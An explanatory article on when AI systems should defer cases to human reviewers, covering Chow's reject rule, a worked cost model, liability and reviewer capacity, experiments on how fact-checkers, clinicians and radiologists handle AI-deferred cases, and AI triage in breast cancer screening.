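# AI deployments that depend on reliable deferral more than on raw accuracy

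## What deferral is and how it changes the cost of using AI

In selective automation, a machine decides some cases alone and people decide the others. Hospitals use it for reading scans, lenders for approving loans, and banks for checking payments. Deferral means that the machine hands a case to a person instead of deciding it; many industries call this referral or escalation. The savings come from the cases that no person reviews, so the value of selective automation depends on how safely the machine decides them. The machine's average accuracy is a poor guide to that because it covers both the cases the machine decides and the cases it defers.

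A letter-sorting machine can illustrate most of the terms. The machine reads the handwritten postcode on each envelope and assigns a confidence to its reading. Out of 1,000 letters, suppose it sorts 900 and leaves 100 for a clerk. The 900 are the accepted cases, which the machine decides without human review. Coverage is the share of all cases that are accepted, here 90%. The selective error rate is the share of accepted cases that the machine gets wrong, so if 9 of the 900 letters go to the wrong town, it is 1%. The review cost is the clerk's time per letter. Calibration is how closely the machine's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated machine is right about nine in ten of the letters it reads with 90% confidence.

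Abstention is a broader term than deferral. A machine that sets a letter aside in a tray has abstained, but it has deferred only if a clerk later handles the letter.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes two reasons for a machine to decline a case. The case may be ambiguous, like a scrawled 1 on an envelope that could as well be a 7. More training data often won't help there, because the envelope lacks the information needed to tell the two apart. Or the case may be unfamiliar, like an address in an alphabet that wasn't in the training data. Unfamiliar cases are riskier, because the machine learned its confidence from the same data as its readings, so it can misread a case and still be confident. Engineers therefore often add a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data before the machine processes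 it. Even then, a confidence threshold that worked last year can fail when the mix of cases shifts, which is a concern in breast cancer screening.

### Chow's reject rule, and a rule for deferral

The theory of deferral is older than nearly all AI systems. In a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, C. K. Chow of IBM worked out the best possible rule for when to decline.

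Chow's rule uses two penalties, one for a wrong answer and one for declining to answer. For each case, the machine calculates the expected penalty for its best available answer. In the simplest setting, this is the probability that the answer is wrong times the penalty for a wrong answer. The machine declines if this exceeds the penalty for declining. If the two are equal, either choice is equally good, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in their restatement of the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*.

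*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example for a yes-or-no question in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining to answer. The machine answers yes if it puts the probability of yes above 80%, answers no if it puts it below 20%, and declines in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same answer because both are above 80%.

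Declining often does little harm compared with an error. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering further medical tests and transferring a caller from a spoken-dialogue system to a customer representative. But a single fixed penalty for declining doesn't account for the chance that the representative will also be wrong.

Putting that in takes one more line of arithmetic. Let L be the cost of an error, c the review cost, h the share of cases that people get wrong, and p the probability that the machine is wrong on the case in hand. If the machine decides, the expected cost is p × L. If a person decides, it is c + h × L. The machine should keep the case when the first is smaller, and dividing through by L gives the cost rule:

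automate the case when p < c/L + h.

The machine's error probability can therefore exceed the person's by up to c/L, because skipping the review saves its cost. This probability, p, applies to a single case. A machine with a high average error rate can still have thousands of cases well below the threshold, while one with a low average may be unable to identify any.

### A worked example

In a simplified example with 10,000 cases, an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20, people get 1% of cases wrong, and the machines cost nothing to run. The cost rule then sets the threshold for deferral at 20/1,000 + 1%, or a 3% chance of error.

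People working alone cost $300,000: $200,000 for 10,000 reviews and $100,000 for 100 errors.

System A is 97% accurate, but its high-confidence answers are wrong as often as its low-confidence ones. Every case therefore has an estimated 3% risk of error, the level at which accepting and deferring cost the same. Accepting a case costs $30 in expected errors. Deferring it costs $20 for the review and $10 for the reviewer's expected errors. System A therefore costs $300,000 whatever share of cases it defers.

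System B is 94% accurate, so it makes 600 errors, twice as many as System A. If it decided every case, those errors would cost $600,000. But it defers the 4,000 cases where its confidence is lowest, and these contain 570 of the 600 errors. The 6,000 accepted cases contain the other 30, a selective error rate of 0.5%, and cost $30,000. The 4,000 deferred cases cost $30 each, or $120,000. The total is $150,000, half of what either people alone or System A would cost. A system that deferred nothing would need to be 98.5% accurate to match that total, with half the error rate of System A.

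The $150,000 advantage depends partly on reviewers getting only 1% of the deferred cases wrong. If they get 4.75% wrong, they make 190 errors, which cost $190,000. Adding $80,000 for the reviews and $30,000 for the machine's own errors brings the total back to $300,000.

The difficulty of the deferred cases can't fully explain a 4.75% error rate among reviewers in this example, though cases that are hard for the machine may well be hard for people too. People working alone make 100 errors. Even if all of them fall among the 4,000 deferred cases, the error rate there is 2.5%, and System B still costs $210,000. To reach 4.75%, people have to do worse on these cases than they did without the machine. Automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, could cause this. System B's suggestion is wrong on 570 of the deferred cases, and reviewers who see the suggestions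 and accept one in three of the wrong ones make 190 errors without adding any of their own. Experiments do find that people behave differently on the cases a machine defers to them.

The other weak point is the assumption that nobody reads the accepted cases. If a regulator, an insurer or a cautious manager insists that someone does, the firm pays for 10,000 reviews again and loses the labour saving. Quality can still improve. Reviewers make 40 errors on the deferred cases, and if the people reading the accepted cases catch none of the machine's 30, the total is 70 errors, down from 100. The total cost is then $270,000. The reduction in errors may still be worth having, but it is a far weaker reason to buy the system.

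### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers usually compare such systems by plotting a curve of selective error rate against coverage, which runs from 0 to 100%. At the right end of the curve, the system decides every case, so its selective error rate equals its ordinary error rate, which is 3% for System A and 6% for System B. Further left, the system defers more cases, starting with those it is least confident about.

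System A's curve is flat at 3%. System B's starts at 6% and drops quickly as coverage falls. Suppose the 2,000 cases with System B's lowest confidence scores contain 450 errors and the next 2,000 contain 120. Deferring the first 2,000 leaves 150 errors in 8,000 accepted cases, so at 80% coverage System B's error rate is about 1.9%, already below System A's. Deferring the next 2,000 lowers it to 0.5%, at 60% coverage. Deferring more cases can remove few further errors because only 30 remain.

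This flattening occurs whenever a machine ranks its cases well. It always defers the riskiest case left, so each deferral removes less expected error than the one before. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies Chow's analysis to physical measurement, describes Chow's trade-off in the same way, with deferral most effective at first and less rewarding as the error target falls.

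The cost rule determines which point on the curve to use. With the threshold at 3%, System B's second batch of 2,000 cases is worth deferring because those cases go wrong 6% of the time on average. The remaining 6,000 go wrong only 0.5% of the time, so they are not worth deferring.

Some organisations can't price both errors and deferrals in dollars, because a missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time don't come in the same units. They can instead set a ceiling on the selective error rate and maximise coverage under it, or fix the coverage and minimise errors. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's cost rule: rank the cases by expected cost of error and defer those above a threshold. Cases exactly at the threshold may need to be decided at random. A finance department that wants a cost rule and a clinical board that wants an error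 ceiling can therefore use the same system and the same ranking, and their disagreement is about where to set the threshold.

### Liability sets the price of an error

L is what a wrong decision costs the firm in refunds, damages, fines and lost customers, and liability rules determine much of it. The table below changes only L and keeps the rest of the worked example fixed, including the 4,000 cases that System B defers.

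| Cost of an error (L) | People alone | System A decides everything | System B decides everything | System B defers 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $210,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $87,000 |
| $1,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| $10,000 | $1,200,000 | $3,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $780,000 |

When errors cost little, accuracy matters more than deferral, which wastes reviewers' time. Letting System A decide everything costs less than having System B defer 4,000 cases until the cost of an error reaches about $350, above which System B costs less. At $10,000 an error, System A costs two and a half times as much as using no machine, while System B is still the cheapest option. The deferral threshold also falls from 21% when an error costs $100 to 1.2% when it costs $10,000. As L grows, c/L approaches zero, and the machine should decide only those cases on which it is about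 as reliable as a person.

A court or regulator may also treat a machine's error more harshly than a person's. If a machine's error costs $2,000 and a person's still costs $1,000, the line in the worked example falls from 3% to 1.5%. But if the people harmed can't recover their losses from the firm, those losses aren't included in the firm's L, and the firm automates more than it would if it had to count everyone's losses.

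False positives and false negatives rarely cost the same. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies systems with two thresholds. The machine classifies cases below the lower threshold as negative and cases above the upper one as positive, and people review the rest. Suppose that letting a fraudulent payment through costs $1,000, blocking an honest one costs $100, a review costs $20, and reviewers never err. The machine can then clear any payment with less than a 2% chance of fraud and block any with more than an 80% chance. The range left for reviewers is wide, and it is not centered on 50% because the two errors have different costs. Where wrongly blocking a case is very costly, or the law forbids a machine to block, there is no upper threshold. The machine is then used only for rule-out, which means declaring cases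 negative so that no person, or one fewer person, examines them.

### A fixed number of reviewers

The cost rule assumes that a firm can always buy another review for $20, but in the short term it often can't. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers situations where the limit is how fast people can review deferred cases, and credits Chow with the first solution, in 1957. The machine still ranks its cases and defers the worst, but the cutoff now depends on the size of the team.

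If System B's owner has staff for only 2,000 reviews, the system has to decide the next 2,000 cases, including 120 it gets wrong, and the total cost rises from $150,000 to $210,000. Each of those extra accepted cases costs $60 in expected errors, compared with $30 for a human review. It would be worth paying up to $50 for each of these reviews, which is a decent reason to hire more reviewers. If the firm instead leaves the line at 3% and lets the queue grow, the delay adds to the cost of review, and can make up most of it for a blocked payment or an urgent scan.

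Muric and Minton work out which cases to review when reviews are limited. If the machine's probabilities are calibrated, reviewers are perfect and both kinds of error count equally, the best cases to review are those nearest 50%, because reviewing a case with probability p of being positive prevents, on average, the smaller of p and 1 − p errors. Their simulations of 10,000 cases, with scores bunched near 0 and 1, also showed regions where further review brought very little benefit. The assumption of perfect reviewers is optimistic, though, and it matters most for the cases near 50% that the framework selects for review.

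### What happens to the deferred cases

Knowing that a system defers 30% of its cases, a buyer still can't tell whether the system is any good. The missing piece is how often people then get those cases right. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, build a procedure around this point for vetting AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step work with tools. The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, measure the reliability of the whole arrangement:

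reliability = coverage × success rate on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × success rate of human review.

For System B in the worked example, this gives 0.6 × 99.5% + 0.4 × 99%, or 99.3%. If reviewers err on 4.75% of deferred cases instead of 1%, accuracy falls to 97.8%. That is about three times as many errors with the same machine and deferral rate.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. A confidence threshold determined which verdicts to accept and which to count as sent to a human reviewer. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it, unchanged, on the other half. A system passed only if the lower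 95% confidence bound on its reliability cleared the target.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost tied when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5% accuracy. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to human review, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work despite its slightly higher accuracy, because Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

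A standard measure of that sorting ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence would score 0.5. Across the 16 systems, the AUROC had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.12), so buyers can't rely on accuracy to find the best sorter. The scores were also low, from 0.56 to 0.71. System B in the worked example would score about 0.85, so its savings illustrate what good deferral could bring, but none of the 16 systems came close to sorting that well by stated confidence on this task.

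Better sorting did not always reduce the review burden either. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate and Qwen sorted better, but meeting the 76% target required reviewing 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Systems tend to repeat the same few confidence values, and a threshold can only fall between those values, so Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced only five distinct confidence values and could meet the target only by deferring every case.

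An owner who sets the threshold by trial needs the system to sort cases well, but doesn't need it to be calibrated. A system that reports 95% confidence when it should report 80% can still be useful if its 95% cases are safer than its 90% cases, because the owner can find the right threshold by testing on past cases with known answers. Computing the threshold directly from L, c and h does require calibration.

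The audit questions also show why abstention and deferral need separate names. For one question in five, the correct verdict was "indeterminate", because the record lacked the data or the case was medically ambiguous. A system that gives that verdict has answered correctly, and if it is confident, the verdict can go through without review.

The study's weak point is that no clinicians reviewed the deferred cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that human review succeeds 90% of the time. When they lowered that figure to 80%, the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and a range of targets, rose from 53% to 76%, and in well over half of the combinations of system and target, every case went to a person. The ranking of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is therefore informative about the two systems' confidence, but the amount of review a hospital would need will remain unknown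 until someone measures how often reviewers succeed.

Counting successes also gives every failure the same weight. For work where a few failures do most of the damage, the procedure allows an extra limit, for example on the probability of a specified severe event or on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Letting L vary by case would have the same effect in the cost rule, so the machine would hand over a risky $50,000 decision but keep a $50 one with the same chance of error.

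### Buying accuracy instead

A firm could also put its money into a better machine and hand less work to people. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model that choice, and ask when partial automation is cheaper than full automation. In their model a firm picks the accuracy of its AI system, and its total cost is

wages × (1 − δ × r) + cost of building and running the AI.

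Here δ is the share of the task that AI could do at all, and r is the share of that work that an AI of the chosen accuracy does in place of people. Full automation (r = 1) requires the AI to reach workers' typical accuracy. To calculate r, Li and colleagues treat a task as the removal of uncertainty about the right answer and credit the AI with the fraction it removes. An AI that narrows 500 possible animal species to a handful has done much of the work, and a zoologist does the rest.

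The cost of building the AI rises steeply at high levels of accuracy, because more data, more training and bigger systems all bring diminishing returns. In the economic model's estimates for a simple two-way classification, a small system automates 80% of the work. Reaching 91% requires four times the data, five times the training steps and a system twenty times the size. At some point, more accuracy costs more than the wages it saves, and the firm does better to stop there and keep some people on.

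Li and colleagues fitted the model to 420 tasks in the US economy that involve vision, from inspecting baggage to classifying wildlife, using a survey of 3,778 people who knew the jobs. If every firm has to build its own system, the work worth automating accounts for 10.8% of the wages and benefits that go to the visual part of these tasks (8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation). The figure covers only computer vision and measures what would be worth automating, not what firms have automated.

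It is also not an estimate of what deferral can save, because "partial" in this model covers any split of the work, including one where the AI narrows down the options on every case and a person finishes each of them. With deferral, as used here, a person never reads some of the cases. Both approaches can save the same number of hours, but deferral also requires someone to ask whether the unread cases are safe.

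Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their numbers support this for firms that build systems alone. But if one system served the whole economy and its users split the development cost, automation would be cost-effective for 99.6% of the same compensation, and 95.8% would be full automation. (Even that is less than 4% of all US labour compensation, since most work isn't visual.) Firms increasingly buy AI as a service, so development costs alone will probably become a weaker reason for partial automation.

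The case for deferral rests on different grounds from the model, which requires the work to reach ordinary human accuracy but puts no further price on mistakes, and so leaves out the $1,000 error. A shared system that matches people on average would still leave some cases well above the cost rule's threshold. Whether it is worth paying someone to read those cases depends on what the errors cost and whether the system can identify them.

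## Two experiments on what people do with the cases an AI hands over

Paying someone to read the risky cases helps only if that person gets enough of them right. The cost rule represents this with a single number, h, the share of cases people get wrong. Much of the research on deferral makes a similar simplification by using decisions people made on their own, often years earlier, and assuming they would decide the same way if a machine had picked the cases. Two experiments are relevant to that assumption, one with members of the public checking facts and one with hospital clinicians making treatment decisions in an online survey. An earlier experiment with radiologists helps explain the results.

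### The fact-checking task

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked which statements an AI should judge alone, which it should hand to people, and whether those people should see the AI's assessment. They ran their experiment in 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and revised the paper in August 2026.

The statements came from FEVEROUS, a public database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and labelled as supported or refuted. After removing unclear ones, the researchers had 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true. Participants saw a statement, the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then used a slider to give their own probability. Anything above 50% counted as answering "true". Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and accurate probabilities improved the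 chance of winning another $20.

The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded how much probability it put on each answer. They then calibrated these scores by grouping statements with similar scores and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, always with the AI's assessment in view. From their answers, the researchers plotted a curve, V(x), the share of statements people get right when they see an assessment of x. They used the curve to predict the accuracy of several ways of dividing the work, most of which they had not yet tried. In the second stage, they tested these predictions with 2,000 new participants, who judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements.

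### When the AI should decide alone

An AI that decides alone answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below. It is therefore right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. A person who sees the same assessment is right with probability V(x). If all errors cost the same and human time is free, the AI should decide alone whenever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x).

This is the cost rule with a review cost of zero and the constant human error rate h replaced by 1 − V(x), which varies from case to case.

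Perfectly rational people would never meet this condition, because anyone who knows the assessment is calibrated can follow it and be right max(x, 1 − x) of the time. Whatever else they know can only help. Automation raises accuracy here because people fail to follow the AI when they should.

The first stage showed where that happens. When the AI's assessment was 50%, following it would have been right half the time, and people were right 62% of the time. At 57%, people were right 64% of the time. But at 81% they were right only 79% of the time, and at 24%, where answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time, they were right 73% of the time. People and the AI were equally accurate at assessments of about 33% and 69%, so the best policy was to let people decide between those values and the AI decide outside them.

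Whether people should see the exact assessment depends on the shape of V(x). The curve was roughly U-shaped (convex), so the average of its values at two points is at least as high as its value at their midpoint. People therefore do at least as well seeing two distinct assessments as seeing only their average. If confident assessments had made people much lazier, the curve could have bent the other way, and hiding some of the information would have been better.

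### What each arrangement achieved

The table gives the second-stage results. Human time is the average over all statements, with zero seconds for those the AI decided.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest and see its assessment | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
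| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide everything without the AI's assessment | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |

Selective automation was the most accurate, but only by 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone. Compared with having people decide everything with AI help, it cut human time by more than half, saving about 24.5 of 44.6 seconds per statement. People still spent roughly 44 seconds on each statement they read, so the saving came from the statements they didn't have to read.

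Showing people the AI's assessment of the deferred statements added 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI is unsure, its assessment gives people little useful information. With the assessment hidden, it was also best to defer slightly fewer statements, which saved another four seconds on average. So nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, rather than from having both judge the same statement.

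A fifth arrangement, in which people decided everything but saw only one of three coarse AI assessments, reached 72.5%. All the first-stage predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without AI help, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people. If so, the deferred statements are slightly harder than average for people too.

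### Overconfidence and reduced effort

Participants put too much faith in their own research. Of the first-stage statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they marked as definitely true, 16% were false. Based on the researchers' estimates of how participants combined their own evidence with the AI's, removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing their tendency to give the AI too little weight would have added only 0.1.

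They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated 100% likely to be true than on those it rated 50%. But the harm to their own judgement was small and mostly confined to statements the AI rated below 25%. This is much milder than reviewers approving cases without reading them, which is an issue in health insurance.

A designer might overstate the AI's confidence to offset people's underreaction to it. The researchers calculated that this would give 74.7% accuracy if people kept taking the inflated figures at face value. Accuracy would drop to 73.3% once people learned to discount them, slightly below the 73.5% that first-stage participants reached with honest assessments.

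### What a stronger model changes

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024, but much better ones have since appeared. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements with web search. They combined Sol's assessments with the V(x) curve from the first stage instead of recruiting new participants, assuming that people would respond to a 70% assessment from Sol just as they had to one from GPT-4o.

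| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements sent to people under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain over the AI alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Accuracy if people decide everything with AI help | 74.1% | 83.0% |

Sol still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but their judgments add very little. Most of these statements lie near the edges of the 33–69% range, where the person and the AI are almost equally likely to be right.

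This calculation treats human time as free, and including its cost further weakens the case for deferral. With GPT-4o, reviewing 45.5% of statements raises accuracy by 2.3 points, so each review prevents about 0.05 errors. With Sol, each review prevents about 0.03. Sending all these statements to people saves money only if an error costs at least about 20 times as much as a review with GPT-4o, or about 35 times as much with Sol. If a review costs $20, those thresholds are roughly $400 and $700 per error. A firm whose errors cost less could still defer only the statements nearest the middle, where people help most.

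With Sol, having a person make every decision as a precaution (the last row of the table) would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%, which is a quarter more errors. It would also use the most human time.

These figures are a projection, and the curve they are based on is its weakest part. People who had worked with Sol for a month might trust it more than the 2024 participants trusted GPT-4o, which would shrink the loss from letting them decide everything. The participants were also lay people checking neutral facts, with no private information about the case. A loan officer who can phone the applicant might add more. The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally serious, which is rarely true in medicine or fraud detection.

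The researchers also checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. The sample is small, but it suggests that Sol's real accuracy is well above 86.4%. The researchers calibrated Sol's scores against the same labels, so label errors can also make Sol look less certain than it should. Some of the 13.9% may therefore not need a person.

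### Clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained

The fact-checkers in the second arrangement knew only that the AI had left them a batch of statements, 57% of them true. A hospital system might instead show an on-screen notice when it declines to answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians who see such a notice decide as they would with no AI.

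The participants were 259 clinicians in nine US states, mostly hospital doctors, along with physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, drawn from the records of 45 real patients. Common causes are heart failure, pneumonia and COPD, a long-term lung disease. Patients may have one of these, several or none, and each condition needs different treatment, so every case involved three separate decisions.

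Clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to use a version that withheld some. The screen showed the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. Before starting, the 134 had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

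The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold. Only about 10% of those 28 were correct. No real system could identify its own mistakes so well, but the method separates how clinicians react to abstention from how well a machine chooses when to abstain. The results below cover only decisions on these 28.

| | No AI | AI's mostly wrong predictions shown | Clinician told that the AI defers |
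|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing people the AI's wrong predictions cut accuracy by 12 points from the no-AI baseline, an effect of automation bias. Withholding those predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points. The remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant, but the confidence intervals were wide, so the loss may still be real.

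The kind of error changed more clearly. When the AI abstained, clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI, but they left out needed ones 42% of the time, a significant rise from 31%. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it, in which case an accuracy figure that counts both errors equally understates the damage.

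They offer two explanations. Some clinicians may have read the notice as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the check at the start. Or the predictions that remained on screen may have drawn their attention to those diagnoses and away from the withheld one. Training might fix the first problem, but the second would be harder to remove because it comes from showing part of an answer. False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used AI tools in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. However, the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups, which also differed in age, sex and profession.

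The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the survey could explain some of the difference from the baseline, though not differences between the two randomised groups. An online survey also lacks the pressure of a real ward, and the clinicians knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

Two of the economists behind the fact-checking experiment had already studied professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference diagnoses.

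The AI's predictions matched those diagnoses better than those of 78% of the participants, yet seeing the predictions did not improve the participants' average performance. Confident predictions that a condition was absent helped, but uncertain predictions did harm, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve performance, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

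Agarwal and colleagues traced the failure to two mistakes. First, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In the researchers' model, a radiologist who reasons correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologists' own. The same model fitted to the fact-checkers gives about 0.8 and 1.6, so they weighted the AI's evidence almost correctly but gave far too much weight to their own.

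Suppose a question starts at even odds, the AI's evidence favours "yes" by 9 to 1, and the person's own independent evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1. Together they favour "yes" by 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. To apply the weights, each piece of evidence's odds are raised to the power of its weight. A typical fact-checker would end up at 50%, and a typical radiologist at about 40%, leaning towards "no" even though the combined evidence favours "yes".

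The fact-checking paper suggests that the difference may arise because professionals know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI score that is high because of that shadow is partly the same evidence. Counting it twice can explain why AI help did harm, because it sometimes moves people the wrong way, whereas someone who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction and improves. When the AI's score was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own estimates on average, when correct reasoning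 would have lowered them.

This makes it less puzzling that the clinicians relied on a wrong AI while the radiologists underweighted a good one. The clinician study measured the effect of AI predictions on cases selected because most of those predictions were wrong. Anyone who gives the AI any weight, even the right amount, will lose accuracy on such cases and may gain it back on the others. The 12-point fall therefore shows that clinicians followed wrong predictions, but not that they trusted the AI too much overall.

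The radiologist experiment leads to much the same division of labour as the fact-checking one. If a reading cost $10 and a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100, the best policy for one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, was to let the AI decide nearly every case. When a missed diagnosis cost enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they did best without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI was an academic model trained only on images, so these shares might well be different with a current system.

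### Is human error on deferred cases fixed?

The evidence is against it, both because deferred cases differ from the average case and because people behave differently when they know a machine is involved.

A wildlife study suggests how large the first effect can be. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of them empty. Individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time about whether a photograph contained an animal. The researchers set their system to defer only the 1% of photographs where deferring seemed most useful, and showed 80 of the deferred photographs to new participants, who were right only about 60% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different people and the researchers had picked the 80 so that the AI was wrong on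 half. Still, a hospital or bank that estimated h from its staff's ordinary error rate could be badly wrong in the same way.

The study also measured the second effect, with a more encouraging result than for the clinicians. With no message, participants were right on 58.4% of the deferred photographs. Telling them that the AI had deferred, without revealing its prediction, raised this to 61.9%. The notice may have made people look harder. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the wildlife system withheld its whole answer, while the hospital system withheld one prediction and left others on the screen. This is plausible, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm it.

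People also adjust to what they learn about the cases they receive. In one calculation from the fact-checking study, the AI confirms the statements it rates above 58%, and people judge the rest without seeing its assessments. If people judged these as they judge an ordinary mix, they would get 61.2% right. The prediction rises to 65.3% when it accounts for people knowing that the remaining statements are more often false. So a fixed h can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

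The cost rule still holds, but h has to be measured on deferred cases, with the same screens and messages that staff will use. Suppose c/L is 2% and people err on 1% of ordinary cases, so the deferral threshold is 3%. If they err on 10% of deferred cases, the threshold for such cases rises to 12%, and the machine should keep many cases it would have handed over. The cases still deferred may be even harder, so the owner has to measure h again after changing the threshold. When a missed case is worse than a false alarm, a single error rate isn't enough. For example, the clinicians' overall accuracy fell by an amount that could be chance, but their rate of missed treatments rose by a third.

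On all this evidence, the safer default is to withhold the AI's guess on cases it defers. Withholding it barely hurt the fact-checkers' performance and prevented some of the clinicians' errors, and the radiologists did better without it on most deferred cases. It is less clear whether to tell people that the AI has deferred, and that probably needs a trial in each setting.

None of these experiments followed people for long. The first fact-checking stage took the median participant 44 minutes, and the clinicians' survey took about 20. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that most deferral methods ignore changes in human reliability from causes such as fatigue. They train a system to predict those changes from a person's recent record. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), a person's accuracy first rises with practice and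 then falls with workload, so each case handed over affects how well the person handles the next. A system that defers too much would then raise its reviewers' error rate.

Skill may also fade over months or years. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which delegating work to an AI can improve results at first but eventually leave a person performing worse than if they had never used it. To detect this, the paper proposes giving people randomly chosen test tasks and tracking their errors over time. A firm that lets an AI handle the easy cases could do the same by sending reviewers some of those cases, ones it already knows the answers to, and having them work without the AI's help.

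## Breast cancer screening: which mammograms need a second reader, or any reader

In breast cancer screening, healthy women have breast X-rays, called mammograms, usually every two or three years in Europe. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, colleagues usually discuss the scan and decide whether to recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Interval cancers are those that get past both readers and are diagnosed before the next screening. Tracking them is the main way to check what a reading method misses.

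Nearly all screening mammograms show no cancer. Of every 1,000 women screened in Norway's programme in 2024, 72 had a scan that went to discussion, 32 came back for tests and about 6 had a cancer detected (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*). For the 928 women whose scans didn't go to discussion, two radiologists read the scan and neither saw anything suspicious. Software that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is useless for judging an AI here. The AI needs to pick out a large group of scans with almost no cancer in it, which the programme could then give to one reader instead of two, or to none.

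### One reader instead of two

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested the more cautious version. It used Transpara, a commercial AI system that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans getting each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of ways to fit AI into screening, reports that the radiologists could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas when the score was 8 or more. A person still read every scan, so in the report's terms the AI's coverage was zero, and it could rule out only the second reading.

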